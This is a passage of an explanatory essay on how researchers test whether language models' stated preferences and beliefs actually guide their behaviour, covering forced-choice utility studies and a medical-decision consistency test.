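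Forced choices may instead measure a model's judgement of what counts as a good answer to a question about values. A rule such as "more lives saved is better" is enough to produce very stable answers. In the same study, fitted utility almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 within any one nationality, religion or species. A model could apply this rule when asked to compare two outcomes but not when deciding how carefully to translate a paragraph.

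Perfect stability under changes of order, labels and wording would not show whether a system acts on a preference, because these changes all keep the task the same. To test that, we have to change the task so that the preference ought to matter in a different way, as Zhou and Ackerman did. Even then, the answer may depend on which behaviour we look at. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

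Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on stated beliefs in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, in a separate conversation, what to do. They tested whether a "perturbed utility maximiser" could hold the stated beliefs and make those decisions. Such an agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty that depends on its choice probabilities, and an agent that follows the softmax rule is one example. The agent's utility may depend on the action and the patient's true condition, but not on the case description, because otherwise any behaviour would fit some utility function.

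This allows two tests that don't require knowing the model's utility function. First, if the model's stated probability reflects everything it knows about the disease, its decision shouldn't help us predict who is ill once we know that probability. Second, if there are only two actions, such as treating and waiting, and the disease makes treatment more worthwhile, the model should choose treatment at least as often when it gives the disease a higher probability.

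In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained some information about the patients that their stated probabilities left out. The strongest models left out little, so their decisions were close to those of a noisy utility maximiser acting on their stated probabilities.
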